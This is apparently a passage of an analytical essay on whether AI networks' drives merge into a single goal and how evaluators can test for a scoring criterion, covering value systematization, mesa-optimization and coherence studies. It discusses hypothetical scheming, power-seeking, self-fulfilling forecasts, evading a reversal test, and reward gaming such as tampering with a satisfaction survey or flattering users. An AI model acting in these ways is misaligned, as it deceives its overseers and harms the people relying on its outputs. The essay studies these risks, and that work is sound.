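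This is a good reason not to assume that the drives an experimenter measures today will dominate later, but a weaker reason to expect that only one drive will. Soares predicts that the reflecting system would fill the universe with something other than diamond, which assumes that reflection ends with one thing to maximize. But people often resolve a conflict between their values in one case and leave the rest of their values unchanged.

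### How narrow values could become cases of a broad one

In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a process that could merge several drives into one goal. He suggests that an agent may come to treat its existing values as instances of a simpler and broader one. Scientists do this with beliefs, as when physicists recognized Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Utilitarians do it with values when they replace many moral intuitions with a concern for total welfare. An AI that had learned to value curiosity, access to tools and stockpiles of resources might systematize these values into the goal of gaining power over the world. One that valued obedience and human morality might end up trying to do what people would have wanted under ideal conditions.

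Ngo thinks two pressures determine how far contextual drives merge into one goal. Simplicity pushes a network toward one broad value instead of many narrow ones, and he points to grokking as a sign that training tends toward simple solutions. Conservatism, the pressure to keep existing values, works against merging. Gradient descent creates some of this pressure because it changes a network in small steps.

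Simplicity can also make values narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. Suppose developers take an AI that values acquiring resources and train it further in an environment where money is the only resource. Valuing money would then earn as much reward, and if that value is simpler to represent, it may replace the broader one. A simple value can also require complicated reasoning to apply, such as working out how a lie affects welfare, so the network as a whole may not get any simpler. Further training also doesn't always replace several narrow rules with a general one, as Pythia's arithmetic showed.

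A commenter who had once proposed a nearly identical model asked why an agent would accept this. If it values X, Y and Z, and W is a simple idea that generates all three, it can use W as a shortcut and keep checking the results against X, Y and Z, so it has no reason to start caring about W instead. The commenter added that people systematize their values mostly by doing moral philosophy, which is very unlike gradient descent.

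Ngo replied that the old values are often too vague to check against. Someone with a rule against lying and a rule against causing harm has no procedure for cases where the two conflict, or even for deciding what counts as a lie. A broader value settles these questions, and may change what the old rules mean. Another commenter pointed out that the agent could instead add an exception, "in this situation, the first rule wins". Chess expertise seems to develop this way, through finer rules with more exceptions.

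Ngo's reply explains why an agent would want some way to settle conflicts between its drives, but a growing list of exceptions also settles them. He grants that people rarely feel an urge to systematize their taste in food, and he expects early advanced AIs to be more conservative than people because networks are less limited in space and data than brains. He also agrees that the account is very speculative. His most important point for someone checking whether drives merge is his warning to shard theorists that some drives in a coalition can end up with almost no influence. In his example, someone who values honesty for its own sake becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty is only a means, and starts lying whenever it helps.

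### Whether a planner takes over

Another critic regards shards as a middle stage between simple heuristics and an agent with one goal. On this view, a capable system has a planner that can study the system's own urges and work out what they are for. Suppose someone who avoids spiders bets that he can sleep in an abandoned house. He doesn't picture the night in detail, so he doesn't think of spiders, and his aversion isn't triggered until he wakes with one on him. If he had known "avoid spiders" as an explicit goal, he could have reasoned that old houses contain spiders and turned down the bet. The critic expects the planner to keep inferring broader goals from narrower ones, treating "avoid spiders" and "avoid ambushes" as hints of something like "avoid death", until a single goal covers all the system's urges.

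A defender of shard theory replied that planning happens when the shards' outputs become their next inputs, much as a language model extends a text one token at a time, so there is no separate planner. On this view, an agent can learn to check its plans for spiders, but it still rejects the plans that contain them because of its old aversion. The defender also doubted that many children who start out with "don't kill" and "be a good friend" ever give these up for a theory.

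The dispute is partly about architecture, so researchers could settle it for a given network by disabling the original aversion to spiders. If a planner has taken over, the network should still avoid spiders. If the defender is right, the network should still notice the spiders but go ahead with the plan.

The critic also argued that training would favor a system that aims directly at reward, because it could build whatever habits a new environment required and so do at least as well as any fixed set of habits. Such a system would then score well if training reached it, but gradient descent may not be able to get there through a series of small improvements. The critic himself described his account of the route as roundabout.

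### Why the goal should be fixed

In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the blogger nostalgebraist questioned the end point of this merging, a powerful AI with one fixed goal. Such an AI would have many abilities, such as modeling physical systems and inferring what people are thinking, and these would account for everything it does well. A wrapper around them would hold the final goal and direct the abilities, and nothing learned through them could change the goal. An agent that already has a fixed goal has a reason to protect it, which explains how the goal would last but doesn't explain how it would form.

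One respondent to *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* expected real learning systems to have something closer to a spread of possible goals that depends strongly on context and shifts as the system meets new situations. The drives in such a system might bargain with each other, and whether that merges them into one goal depends on the terms of the bargain.

Suppose bargaining among the toddler's three likings sets fixed weights of 3 for juice, 2 for the ball and 1 for her aunt in every room. She then has one ranking and no cycle, but her aunt's company loses in both rooms where it is on offer. If the bargain instead lets each liking decide her choice in the room where it formed, each wins once and the cycle continues. A drive with any bargaining power might well favor the second arrangement.

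A standard argument for merging is that others can exploit an agent whose preferences form a cycle. If the toddler has the ball, she'll trade it and a sticker for juice in the kitchen, then the juice and a second sticker for time with her aunt in the living room, then that time and a third sticker for the ball in the playroom. She has the ball again but has lost three stickers. Training would penalize this pattern only if it included such sequences of trades. Even then, as defenders of shard theory point out, coherence theorems constrain an agent's choices without specifying how it makes them.

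### What a theory of subagents proves

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, give a mathematical account of when parts can form a whole that suits all of them. They represent each subagent i by a probability distribution P_i over a finite set of outcomes, and take log P_i(o) as the value it places on outcome o. A subagent that gives an outcome a high probability therefore counts as wanting it. The whole is the logarithmic pool

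P(o) = (1/Z) · Π_i P_i(o)^β_i

where the weights β_i sum to 1 and Z rescales the result to a probability distribution. A subagent gains from joining if

Δ_i = E_P[log P_i] − E_{P_i}[log P_i]

is positive, meaning that it expects more value when the pool determines the outcome than when it does so alone.

With only two outcomes, the subagents can't all gain from pooling. The pool's probability for outcome A lies between those of its two members. If both favor A, the one that favors it more strongly loses, and if they favor different outcomes, both lose. With three or more outcomes, all the subagents can gain. Suppose two equally weighted subagents each give outcome C a probability of 0.89. The first gives A 0.10 and B 0.01, and the second swaps those two values. The pool gives C about 0.934 and the others about 0.033 each, which raises each subagent's expected value from −0.38 to −0.34. Both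 gain because pooling lowers the combined probability of A and B, the outcomes they disagree about.

Linear pooling, which averages the probabilities directly, can never benefit one subagent without harming another. Under logarithmic pooling, some collections of subagents can't all benefit either, whatever their weights. Even when a subagent benefits, its own parts may not. For example, a drive for an orderly life could do well in a coalition while the drive for sleep that is part of it does badly.

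In another theorem, Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution with no zero probabilities can be split into any number of distinct subagents. A real network can therefore always be described as a coalition, and the description is no evidence that the network contains one. The pool can also always be described as one agent. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a weighted sum of the subagents' values, the same form as the toddler's influences when their strengths stay fixed. The analysis holds the preceding text fixed and considers a single moment, so it can't show whether the weights change from one context to another, which is what shard theorists and their critics disagree about.

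The choice of log-probability as utility is also doubtful. Lee and colleagues justify it by noting that training maximizes the log-probability of the training data. But training averages over the data, while their measure of benefit averages over what the pool itself would produce. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7, and it rains on 70% of such days. Training would penalize the forecaster for moving to certainty. By the measure of benefit, certain rain would raise its value from −0.61 to −0.36, as if it preferred rain. The assumption suits a system that acts to bring about what it predicts, but for a pure predictor it assumes a preference that would need separate evidence.

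The pooling formula fits better. Most language models end by adding up scores and converting them to probabilities, which is equivalent to logarithmic pooling if the scores come from separate parts. But the parts of a network have no way to opt out, and gradient descent updates them whether or not they benefit. Lee and colleagues say their analysis of personas is a theoretical baseline and does not identify mechanisms in any particular model.

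### Stated preferences that fit one ranking

Experiments on language models provide some evidence about whether preferences become more unified as models improve. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) call preferences coherent if they are complete (any two outcomes can be compared) and transitive (they contain no cycles). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models to choose between pairs by answering "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

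They then fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of preferring x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts the scaled difference in utility to a probability using the normal curve. The better this fits, the closer the answers come to a single ranking with some noise.

The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, far below the rate for random choices. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers conclude that value systems have emerged in these models and influence their choices.

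The design can't support all of those claims. Combining results from the two answer orders makes a model that always answers "A" look indifferent when it is inconsistent. Every pairwise question also used the same neutral wording, so a model could give perfectly transitive answers and still follow different drives when it writes code, comforts a user or negotiates a price. Naming a painting is also only a statement, and it doesn't show that the model would work toward an outcome.

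A simpler explanation of the trend is that larger models represent more accurately which outcomes people generally consider good, and their answers reflect this more consistently. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models become more alike as the models improve, and they suspect overlapping training data is the cause. This convergence fits the simpler explanation, but it fits equally well with the models sharing real values.

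### Errors that scatter

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things on different attempts. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average behavior and the right answer, and variance is how much individual attempts differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and close to 1 if its mistakes nearly cancel out.

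They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Long reasoning usually means a hard question, so they also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half had clearly higher incoherence than the shorter half, although accuracy was similar. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on hard questions was noisy.

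Hägele and colleagues also trained networks to imitate an optimizer moving step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily. A network trained toward only one target can therefore still miss it in scattered ways.

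Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper predicts that failures of advanced AI will more often resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the paper's technical sense of "incoherence" is far from the ordinary one, and that its experiments would not support conclusions about future alignment whatever their results. One commenter on the post added that the share of error due to variance is weak evidence of whether a system reasons incoherently.

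A calculation with the measure used for programming tasks supports them. Suppose a model's code fails a certain test in a fraction p of attempts. The squared bias is p², the variance is p(1 − p), and the total error is p, so the incoherence (variance divided by total error) is 1 − p. A model that fails the test 90% of the time has an incoherence of 0.1. If it improves until it fails only 10% of the time, its incoherence rises to 0.9, even though it has become more dependable by ordinary standards.

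Two other critiques concern causes. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment, which groups questions by reasoning length, is consistent with more than one conclusion. Comparing attempts at the same question partly addresses this, but a model may also reason longer after it has already made an error, in which case the error would cause the extra length. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the single number combines at least three kinds of failure that need different remedies.

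The choice of tasks limits the prediction further. The tasks had right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives matched what the developers wanted the models to do on them. They acknowledge that consistent error could dominate if the objective were badly specified. So the experiments show how models fail at tasks they were in effect trying to do, but give little indication of how a model with a wrong goal would behave.

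### Whether both measurements can be right

The two studies measure different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether better models are more coherent. Mazeika and colleagues combine repeated answers to find a ranking of outcomes, while Hägele and colleagues measure how much repeated answers vary. A model might prefer A to B in 70% of attempts, B to C in 70% and A to C in 85%. These figures fit a single ranking almost perfectly, with equal variances and evenly spaced utilities, even though 30% of the answers about neighboring outcomes contradict it. The answers in Mazeika's study were also a single letter, whereas incoherence in Hägele's study grew over long chains of reasoning, where small deviations can accumulate.

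Both findings can be true of the same model, which could have a stable order of preference when asked and still pursue any one task erratically. Neither study shows drives merging, because neither compares a model's priorities across the kinds of situation that might have produced different priorities. A direct test would repeat the three-setting experiment on versions of a network saved at different stages of training, and then on larger networks trained the same way. If drives merge, the cycles should become rarer, and changing one internal value should increasingly affect choices in every setting.

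### How long a finding lasts

Until someone runs that test, anyone judging a network's goals should assume that findings about them may not hold for later models. Hägele and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released several newer models since. Mazeika and colleagues published even earlier. Both sets of results are still evidence about the models tested, but applying them to a current model means extrapolating a trend.

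The record should name the exact version of the model and the date of the test, because developers often update a model under the same name. It should also describe the setup, because a product that combines many attempts can be much steadier than the model inside it. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. A useful entry might read: "Version of 3 March, tested on 10 March, single attempts of up to 20 steps, no memory between sessions; followed different priorities in coding and in conversation."

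Further training can merge or discard drives, so this finding can't be relied on after the next update. If the developers leave the parameters alone and the model keeps no memory, the finding should hold for situations like those in the test, but it doesn't cover unfamiliar ones. Ngo suggests that an AI might systematize its values only when something new forces it to, like a politician who thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning an election. A lasting memory or much longer tasks would give the model more opportunities to do this, so either would be reason enough to repeat the test even if no parameter had changed.

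## Checking whether "the network's scoring criterion" names one thing

Even if all of a network's drives have merged, an evaluator still has to say what the remaining criterion is. The four-step argument about the Scientist AI's Predictor depends on there being one. In a network that ranks hypotheses, "the scoring criterion" can mean four different things:

1. the training loss,
2. the probability the network outputs for each hypothesis,
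3. a quantity inside the network that determines which of several internal candidates shapes the output, or
4. one such quantity that does this on every input.

Any network trained to output probabilities has the first two, whatever its internals. The critiques concern the other two. Defenders of the heuristic-bundle view doubt that most networks use any internal quantity to select among candidates, and shard theorists doubt that a network uses the same one on every input. A deflationist can say that talk of a further criterion only summarizes the outputs. The four-step argument requires at least that the network use an internal quantity to select among candidates.

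### The loss and the output probability

The training loss scores whole networks, not hypotheses. For the Predictor, Bengio and colleagues require a loss that is zero if the Predictor gives the exact posterior on every question and positive otherwise. After training, the developers could delete the code that computes this loss, and the Predictor would still rank hypotheses the same way.

A trained network also may not rank hypotheses in the way that would minimize its loss. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that training almost surely fails to produce a model that satisfies its objective. They call the belief that it succeeds the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. A network of limited size can't represent the best function exactly, a finite sample of data misrepresents the world, and training stops short of the best parameters. These errors can only add to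 the loss, so the assumption holds only if all three are zero. The Predictor largely avoids the error from finite data, because its target is the posterior given a fixed dataset rather than the truth about the world, but the other two errors remain.

The output probability ranks hypotheses but can't explain the ranking. Saying that a network put rain above the sprinkler because it gave rain a higher probability only repeats what the network did, and one could say the same of a lookup table. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) face a similar problem in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, where they define when a network represents the process behind its data. They are most interested in representations that one can't easily read off the output, because the task alone would almost force a network to have the ones that one can. By the same standard, finding that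 a network ranks hypotheses by its output probability isn't a discovery, because its developers trained it to produce that probability.

### A length penalty that fits one context

Suppose a network compares two hypotheses, H1 and H2, first in a chat and then in a technical report. The true odds of H1 to H2 are 4 to 1 in both contexts, and H1 takes three more tokens to state. The network gives odds of 4 to 1 in the chat but 1 to 2 in the report.

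An evaluator suspects that the network penalizes long hypotheses and proposes the criterion

score(H) = ln P(H) − λ · length(H)

where P(H) is the true posterior and λ is the penalty per token. If the difference between the two scores gives the network's log odds, then

ln(network's odds) = ln 4 − 3λ

In the chat, the left side is ln 4, so λ has to be 0. In the report, it is ln(1/2), so 3λ = ln 8 and λ = ln 2, or about 0.69. No single λ fits both contexts. A compromise of about 0.35 gives odds of about 1.4 to 1 in each, which is too low for the chat and favors the wrong hypothesis in the report.

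The evaluator could let λ depend on the context, with 0 for chats and ln 2 for reports. The criterion then fits perfectly, but only because it has two adjustable numbers for two observations. As long as the hypotheses differ in length, some λ will match any odds at all. With three or more hypotheses in each context, one λ may not be enough, but the evaluator can add a term for rare words, another for a confident tone, and so on. Eventually she could just define the penalty for each hypothesis in each context c as

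penalty(H, c) = ln P(H | c) − ln Q(H | c)

where Q is the network's output. Subtracting this penalty from ln P(H | c) leaves ln Q(H | c), so the criterion reproduces whatever the network did. It would work equally well for a table of probabilities that someone had filled in by rolling dice. This is the triviality problem. If a criterion can have as many exceptions as it needs, every network has one, and attributing it to a network explains nothing.

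World models have the same problem. If researchers may use any function to translate a network's activations into a model of the world, they can pick a function and call its result the model. Li and colleagues therefore allow only simple functions, such as linear ones, from a class that the researcher specifies in advance. Someone evaluating scoring criteria can likewise decide which terms to allow before looking at the outputs.

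A criterion that depends on context can still be informative. Suppose the evaluator tries fifty more pairs of hypotheses in technical reports, and λ = ln 2 fits them all. For a pair with true odds of 4 to 1 and a difference of five tokens, this value predicts odds of 1 to 8. One number then accounts for fifty results that could have come out differently. Li and colleagues call a world model "local" if it works only for some inputs, and they speculate that local models are the most one can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

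A network may also use different methods on different inputs. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) used interventions to study four mechanisms in one network that solves algebra problems from examples in its input. The network can copy an answer it has already seen, copy one with the two terms swapped, recognize an element that leaves the others unchanged, or rule out answers by cancellation. Ruling out answers is at least a step toward comparing candidates, but copying isn't. An evaluator who found a criterion in the cancellation mechanism would have no reason to expect the same criterion on problems the network solves by copying.

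Even within one context, a network's outputs don't determine how to describe its criterion. A penalty of ln 2 per token has the same effect as halving a hypothesis's prior probability for each extra token. So for technical reports, one evaluator could say that the network is biased against long hypotheses, and another that it applies Bayes' rule correctly with a prior that strongly favors short ones. The second description sounds less like a flaw, but both predict the same odds on every pair of hypotheses.

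### One step of gradient descent in an attention layer

Researchers have found a much more definite candidate for a criterion in networks that do in-context learning, which means learning from examples in the input without changing the parameters. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) studied a simple case in which the input lists pairs (x, y) and a new x, and the network has to predict the missing y. They showed that a single layer of linear attention, which omits the usual rescaling of attention weights to sum to one, can give the same answer as one step of gradient descent.

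Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the pattern is y = 2x. A model that predicts w · x and starts at w = 0 has half the squared error

L(w) = ½(w − 2)² + ½(2w − 4)²

The slope at w = 0 is −2 − 8 = −10. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves w to 1, so the model predicts 3 for x = 3. Linear attention instead multiplies each example's y by the product of its x and the new x, adds the results and scales the sum:

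0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 0.1 × 30 = 3

The two calculations agree for any examples, because they multiply and add the same numbers in a different order. (The 2022 paper averages the error over the examples instead of adding it up, which would make the step size 0.2 here.)

Training alone produces this solution. von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer on a stream of new regression problems, usually with ten examples each. On 10,000 further problems, its predictions nearly matched those of one gradient step with a well-chosen step size. After a simple rescaling, its weights also matched those they had derived by hand, and averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer with the same loss.

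Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues followed up with *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), in which they trained networks to predict the next item in sequences generated by simulated dynamical systems. They found the same one-step method in single layers and signs of a more elaborate version in deeper networks. They called the mechanism a mesa-optimizer and the squared error its mesa-objective.

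### Reducing an error or adding up products

It isn't obvious that the single layer has squared error as its criterion. The layer only multiplies and adds. It doesn't compute that the error is 10 at w = 0 and 2.5 at w = 1, and it doesn't list or compare candidate values of w. Someone who had never heard of gradient descent could describe the layer completely as a weighted sum.

The layer doesn't minimize squared error, since the minimum is at w = 2, where the prediction for x = 3 would be 6. It can even make the error much worse. If the examples are (10, 20) and (20, 40), which follow the same pattern, the layer's formula gives w = 100 and predicts 300 for x = 3. Half the squared error rises from 1,000 to about 2.4 million. In the 2022 study, the trained layers' error also grew quickly when the inputs covered a wider range than in training, as did the error of gradient descent with the same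 fixed step size.

The layer takes one step of a fixed size down the squared error, but it does not minimize that error. For this layer, the gradient-step description is equivalent to the weighted sum, so no experiment on the layer could favor one over the other. The gradient-step description is still useful for explaining why training arrived at these weights.

A deeper network can store the remaining errors and use them to correct its answer. In the hand-built version, each layer also replaces every example's y with the part that the prediction has not yet accounted for. After the first layer, the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) become (1, 1) and (2, 2). The second layer then adds 0.1 × (1 × 1 + 2 × 2) × 3 = 1.5 to the prediction, which becomes 4.5. A third layer would bring it to 5.25, closer to the right answer of 6. An experimenter could test this by changing the second remaining error from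 2 to 0, which should make the second layer add 0.3 instead of 1.5.

Trained deep networks don't follow this recipe exactly. Those in the 2022 study did better than plain gradient descent and closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. *Context Collapse* (2026), a review of theories of in-context learning, reports that Ahn and colleagues showed that the best network in their setting takes a single "preconditioned" step, which rescales the gradient to make faster progress. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained networks use a second-order method, which takes the curvature of the error into account, rather than gradient descent. These accounts differ on how a network reduces the squared error, so an evaluator could be fairly confident of the criterion but unsure of the algorithm.

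### Several criteria for one prediction

Unfortunately, the same prediction can also come from a different criterion. Suppose a network minimizes half the squared error plus a penalty of (5/2)w² for large weights. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the minimum is at

w = (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) / (1² + 2² + 5) = 10/10 = 1

so this network also predicts 3 for x = 3. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if the prior for w is a bell curve around 0 whose variance is a fifth of the variance of the noise in y. An observer who saw only this prediction couldn't tell whether the network had taken one gradient step, fully minimized a penalized error or computed a posterior average.

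Testing the network on a wider range of inputs would help separate the explanations. For the examples (10, 20) and (20, 40), the penalized criterion gives a w of about 1.98 and a prediction of about 5.9, while the single step predicts 300. Other inputs may not separate the explanations. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* studies prompts with a very large number of examples.

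This 2025 paper shows that, in the limit of infinitely long prompts, training brings an attention layer's average error down to the Bayes risk, the lowest any method could achieve. Every method that reaches this minimum makes essentially the same predictions, so we can't tell from the predictions which criterion produced them.

### Three tests for a scoring criterion

Attributing a criterion to a network is informative only if the attribution could have turned out to be wrong. Three tests can show whether it is more than a redescription of the outputs:

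1. The criterion predicts the network's rankings on inputs that the evaluator did not use to choose it.
2. It needs fewer adjustable numbers than the table of outputs it replaces.
3. Changing the corresponding quantity inside the network changes the rankings as the criterion predicts.

A criterion that passes the first two tests is a good summary of behavior. It must also pass the third to count as an internal quantity that selects among candidates, and must pass it on every kind of input to count as the network's single criterion.

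The single λ fails the first test when the evaluator moves from the chat to the report. A separate λ for reports passes the first two tests if it holds for fifty new pairs. To apply the third test, the evaluator must find a signal for length inside the network and remove it. Removing it should restore odds of 4 to 1 in the report.

The regression networks do well on the first test, partly because the criterion predicts their mistakes. The networks in the 2023 study learned to treat each item in a sequence as an input and the next item as its answer. When von Oswald and colleagues later gave them regression problems, with inputs and answers alternating, the networks also learned from false pairs, each joining one example's answer to the next example's input. If the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) arrive as 1, 2, 2, 4, the false pair is (2, 2), and the best-fitting weight for all three pairs is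 about 1.56 instead of 2. An ordinary least-squares calculation on the same kind of pairs produced a similar error curve, with a brief rise before the fall.

The second test was less decisive. For deep networks with linear attention, von Oswald and colleagues found a formula that replaces the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with 16 and loses almost no accuracy. But they struggled to interpret the formula as mesa-optimization, so a description can be much simpler than the network without specifying a criterion. They got better evidence by comparing the networks with the theoretical optimizer they had derived. They tuned the optimizer's settings to predict as well as possible, not to imitate the networks, and its error still closely matched the networks' error.

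For the third test, an evaluator also has to confirm that her change took effect, because otherwise an unchanged ranking could just mean that the intervention had failed. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) did this by verifying that its intervention had redistributed 16–24% of the attention in language models before testing whether their behavior changed in the predicted direction. The paper also cites earlier work in which changing a classifier's attention often had little effect on its predictions. The resemblance of attention weights to scores isn't enough to show that they determine the output.

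### Applying the tests to the Predictor

Even the Predictor's output probability can be ambiguous, because Bengio and colleagues use Q(y | x) for both its immediate answer and its average over the Explainer's proposals. If H1 ranks first in the immediate answer but H2 ranks first in the average, an evaluator who reports "the Predictor's ranking" has to say which one she means.

The natural candidate for the Predictor's criterion is the posterior. The first test is difficult because nobody can compute the posterior for most interesting questions, but researchers could use small artificial worlds where they can compute it, as in the regression studies. They could also check whether the Predictor's answers are consistent with each other. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing it on paraphrases, translations and contradictions, and on pairs of questions, one about whether a claim is true and the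 other about whether someone made it.

Paraphrases would also reveal a length penalty without anyone having to know the true posterior. Two wordings of a hypothesis are equally likely to be true. If a wording that is three tokens longer cuts the hypothesis's odds against a fixed rival to an eighth, the penalty is ln 2 per token in that context. Repeating the comparison in chats, technical reports and legal documents would show whether one λ fits them all. (The longer wording might also be less clear, so the evaluator would need many different paraphrases.)

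"It approximates the posterior" is a short description, which helps with the second test, but it leaves out where the approximation fails. Suppose the Predictor is accurate on nine questions in ten and follows some other pattern on the rest. The posterior explains the accurate answers, but the evaluator needs another criterion for the others. If she can describe those only by listing them, she hasn't found a criterion for them.

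The third test depends on how the Predictor answers. When it answers immediately, an evaluator can't see any candidates, so finding a criterion behind the answer would take probes and interventions like those researchers used on the chess and Sokoban networks. When it uses the Explainer, an evaluator can see the proposed statements and their probabilities, change a probability, and check whether the answer moves by the right amount.

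### Applying the tests to the Explainer

Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation and "not an independent source of truth". The Explainer can still affect the ranking when the system averages over only a few proposals.

Suppose the question is whether a conjecture is true, and the Explainer offers proof sketch A in eight samples out of ten and sketch B in the other two. The Predictor gives the conjecture a probability of 0.9 when it considers A and 0.4 when it considers B. A plain average is

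0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

If further training led the Explainer to offer the two sketches equally often, the average would fall to 0.65. A rival conjecture with a probability of 0.7 would then move from second place to first, even though the Predictor's judgment of each sketch had not changed. An evaluator who had taken those judgments to be the system's scoring criterion could not explain the new ranking.

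The system uses both sketches rather than picking one, and weights each by how often the Explainer proposes it. The ranking therefore depends on at least two quantities, this frequency and the probability the Predictor assigns when considering each sketch. An evaluator would have to vary them separately to see the effect of each.

If anything needs a criterion, the Explainer's own choices do too. It may propose the statements whose truth would most change the answer. An evaluator could test this hypothesis by predicting its proposals for new questions, then measuring how much each proposed statement, and each plausible one it omitted, would change the answer. She should exclude proposals that the designers require from the test. For example, when a question involves someone's claim, the Explainer must include the statement that the claim is true, so she can't learn how it chooses other statements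 from the presence of that one.

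## Checking how a criterion about beliefs could come to steer the world

If the Predictor passes all three tests and the posterior does determine how it ranks hypotheses, it would have a single criterion but not yet a goal. For its answers to steer events, something has to connect the ranking to what happens afterward. That could happen in at least five ways, most of which don't need an objective inside the network.

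### Ranking hypotheses and ranking outcomes

An epistemic criterion scores how well a hypothesis fits some evidence, while a world-directed goal scores how desirable a course of events is. The two scores can vary independently. For example, a regulator and a short seller may both think a bank has a 90% chance of failing, though the regulator dreads the failure and the short seller would profit from it.

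The base objective also takes a different kind of input from a goal about the future. In chess, the loss can take the whole game as input, so a learned goal such as "end up in a winning position" could have the same form as the loss. Outside a game, a loss can use only what the developers record, such as forecasts and past outcomes. It never receives the future of the banking system as input, so a preference about that future can't be a copy of the loss. A network with such a preference must have acquired it by some further step.

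To see what the step has to add, write a for an answer the system could publish, h for a possible future and U(h) for how much the system values that future. A system that chose its answers to serve U would score each one by

V(a) = Σ_h P(h | a is published) · U(h)

A capable Predictor may already have the probabilities, because estimating them is a prediction task. Bengio and colleagues expect an honest Predictor to forecast the effects of its own published answers. But the Predictor lacks the values U, and nothing in it makes its answer depend on V.

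One could object that the difference is only in name. A network that rates chess moves by quality is a classifier, but if somebody always plays its highest-rated move, the same network plays chess.

A reversal test checks whether a system's outputs depend on what people will do with them. Suppose the player starts choosing the *lowest*-rated move. A classifier would still give good moves high ratings, and the player would lose. A system optimizing for a win, with information about the change, would give its best move the lowest rating. A system that detected the test could leave its ratings unchanged, so an unchanged rating is weaker evidence than a changed one. The test also works badly for forecasts that influence the events they describe, since even an honest forecast of such events depends on how people respond.

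### An inner search that starts to count effects

The most familiar route is the last step of the four-step argument, where the criteria of fitting the evidence and matching events look the same on past data. Suppose a newspaper trains a network on twenty years of bank records and then starts publishing its forecasts. Under the evidence criterion, the network goes on estimating how likely each bank is to fail, but under the matching criterion it could forecast a failure because the forecast would lead readers to withdraw their money and so make the bank fail.

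But a criterion that ranks hypotheses by how well they fit the evidence still does so when applied to an unfamiliar bank. New inputs alone don't turn it into a criterion about events. The argument therefore needs an extra premise, either that training instilled the corresponding criterion about events from the start or that something later replaced the criterion about evidence with it.

To use the matching criterion, the network would also have to model its own readers, although the bank records don't show any effects of its answers. This makes the evidence criterion somewhat more likely, but it isn't decisive, because a network that is also trained on ordinary text can learn from that text how readers react to forecasts.

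This route requires a mesa-objective in the mechanistic sense, but the network can have more than one. A network could search under the matching criterion only when it forecasts bank failures, and that would still endanger banks. Shard theory therefore limits the danger to certain contexts but doesn't remove it. The heuristic-bundle view is a stronger objection to this route, because a network that never compares candidates can't compare them by their effects. The deflationary view denies the cause that the argument relies on, but an evaluator can still run the reversal test.

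### Training that selects answers for their effects

Developers can also supply the missing link by rewarding answers for what happens after people act on them. In 2025, the AI safety researchers Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model to predict which motives such training produces. A "cognitive pattern" in this model is anything in a network that produces some of its behavior. For each pattern, the model estimates how strongly the actions that the pattern causes during training lead training to keep it.

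Suppose a company trains a forecasting system on how satisfied its clients are a month after they acted on a forecast. One pattern gives calibrated forecasts and earns an average reward of 0.6. Another makes familiar, low-risk choices look slightly better than they are, so that fewer clients are disappointed, and earns 0.7. Suppose each round of training multiplies a pattern's influence by its average reward. If the second pattern starts with 1% of the influence, it has about half after 30 rounds, because (0.7/0.6)³⁰ is roughly 100. Gradient descent doesn't multiply influence this way, but it also favors the pattern with the higher reward.

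The calculation never mentions what the flattering pattern is aiming at, and it needn't aim at anything. A follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, lists three kinds of pattern that such training would favor:

- Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something close to it, such as reward.
- Schemers want something else in the long run and try to get selected because that gives them power to pursue it.
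- Kludges follow a collection of stand-ins that happened to work in training, such as telling users what they want to hear.

If all three are good at it, they behave the same way in training and differ in deployment. A fitness-seeker in the forecasting system might look for a way to alter the satisfaction survey. A kludge would probably keep recommending familiar brands.

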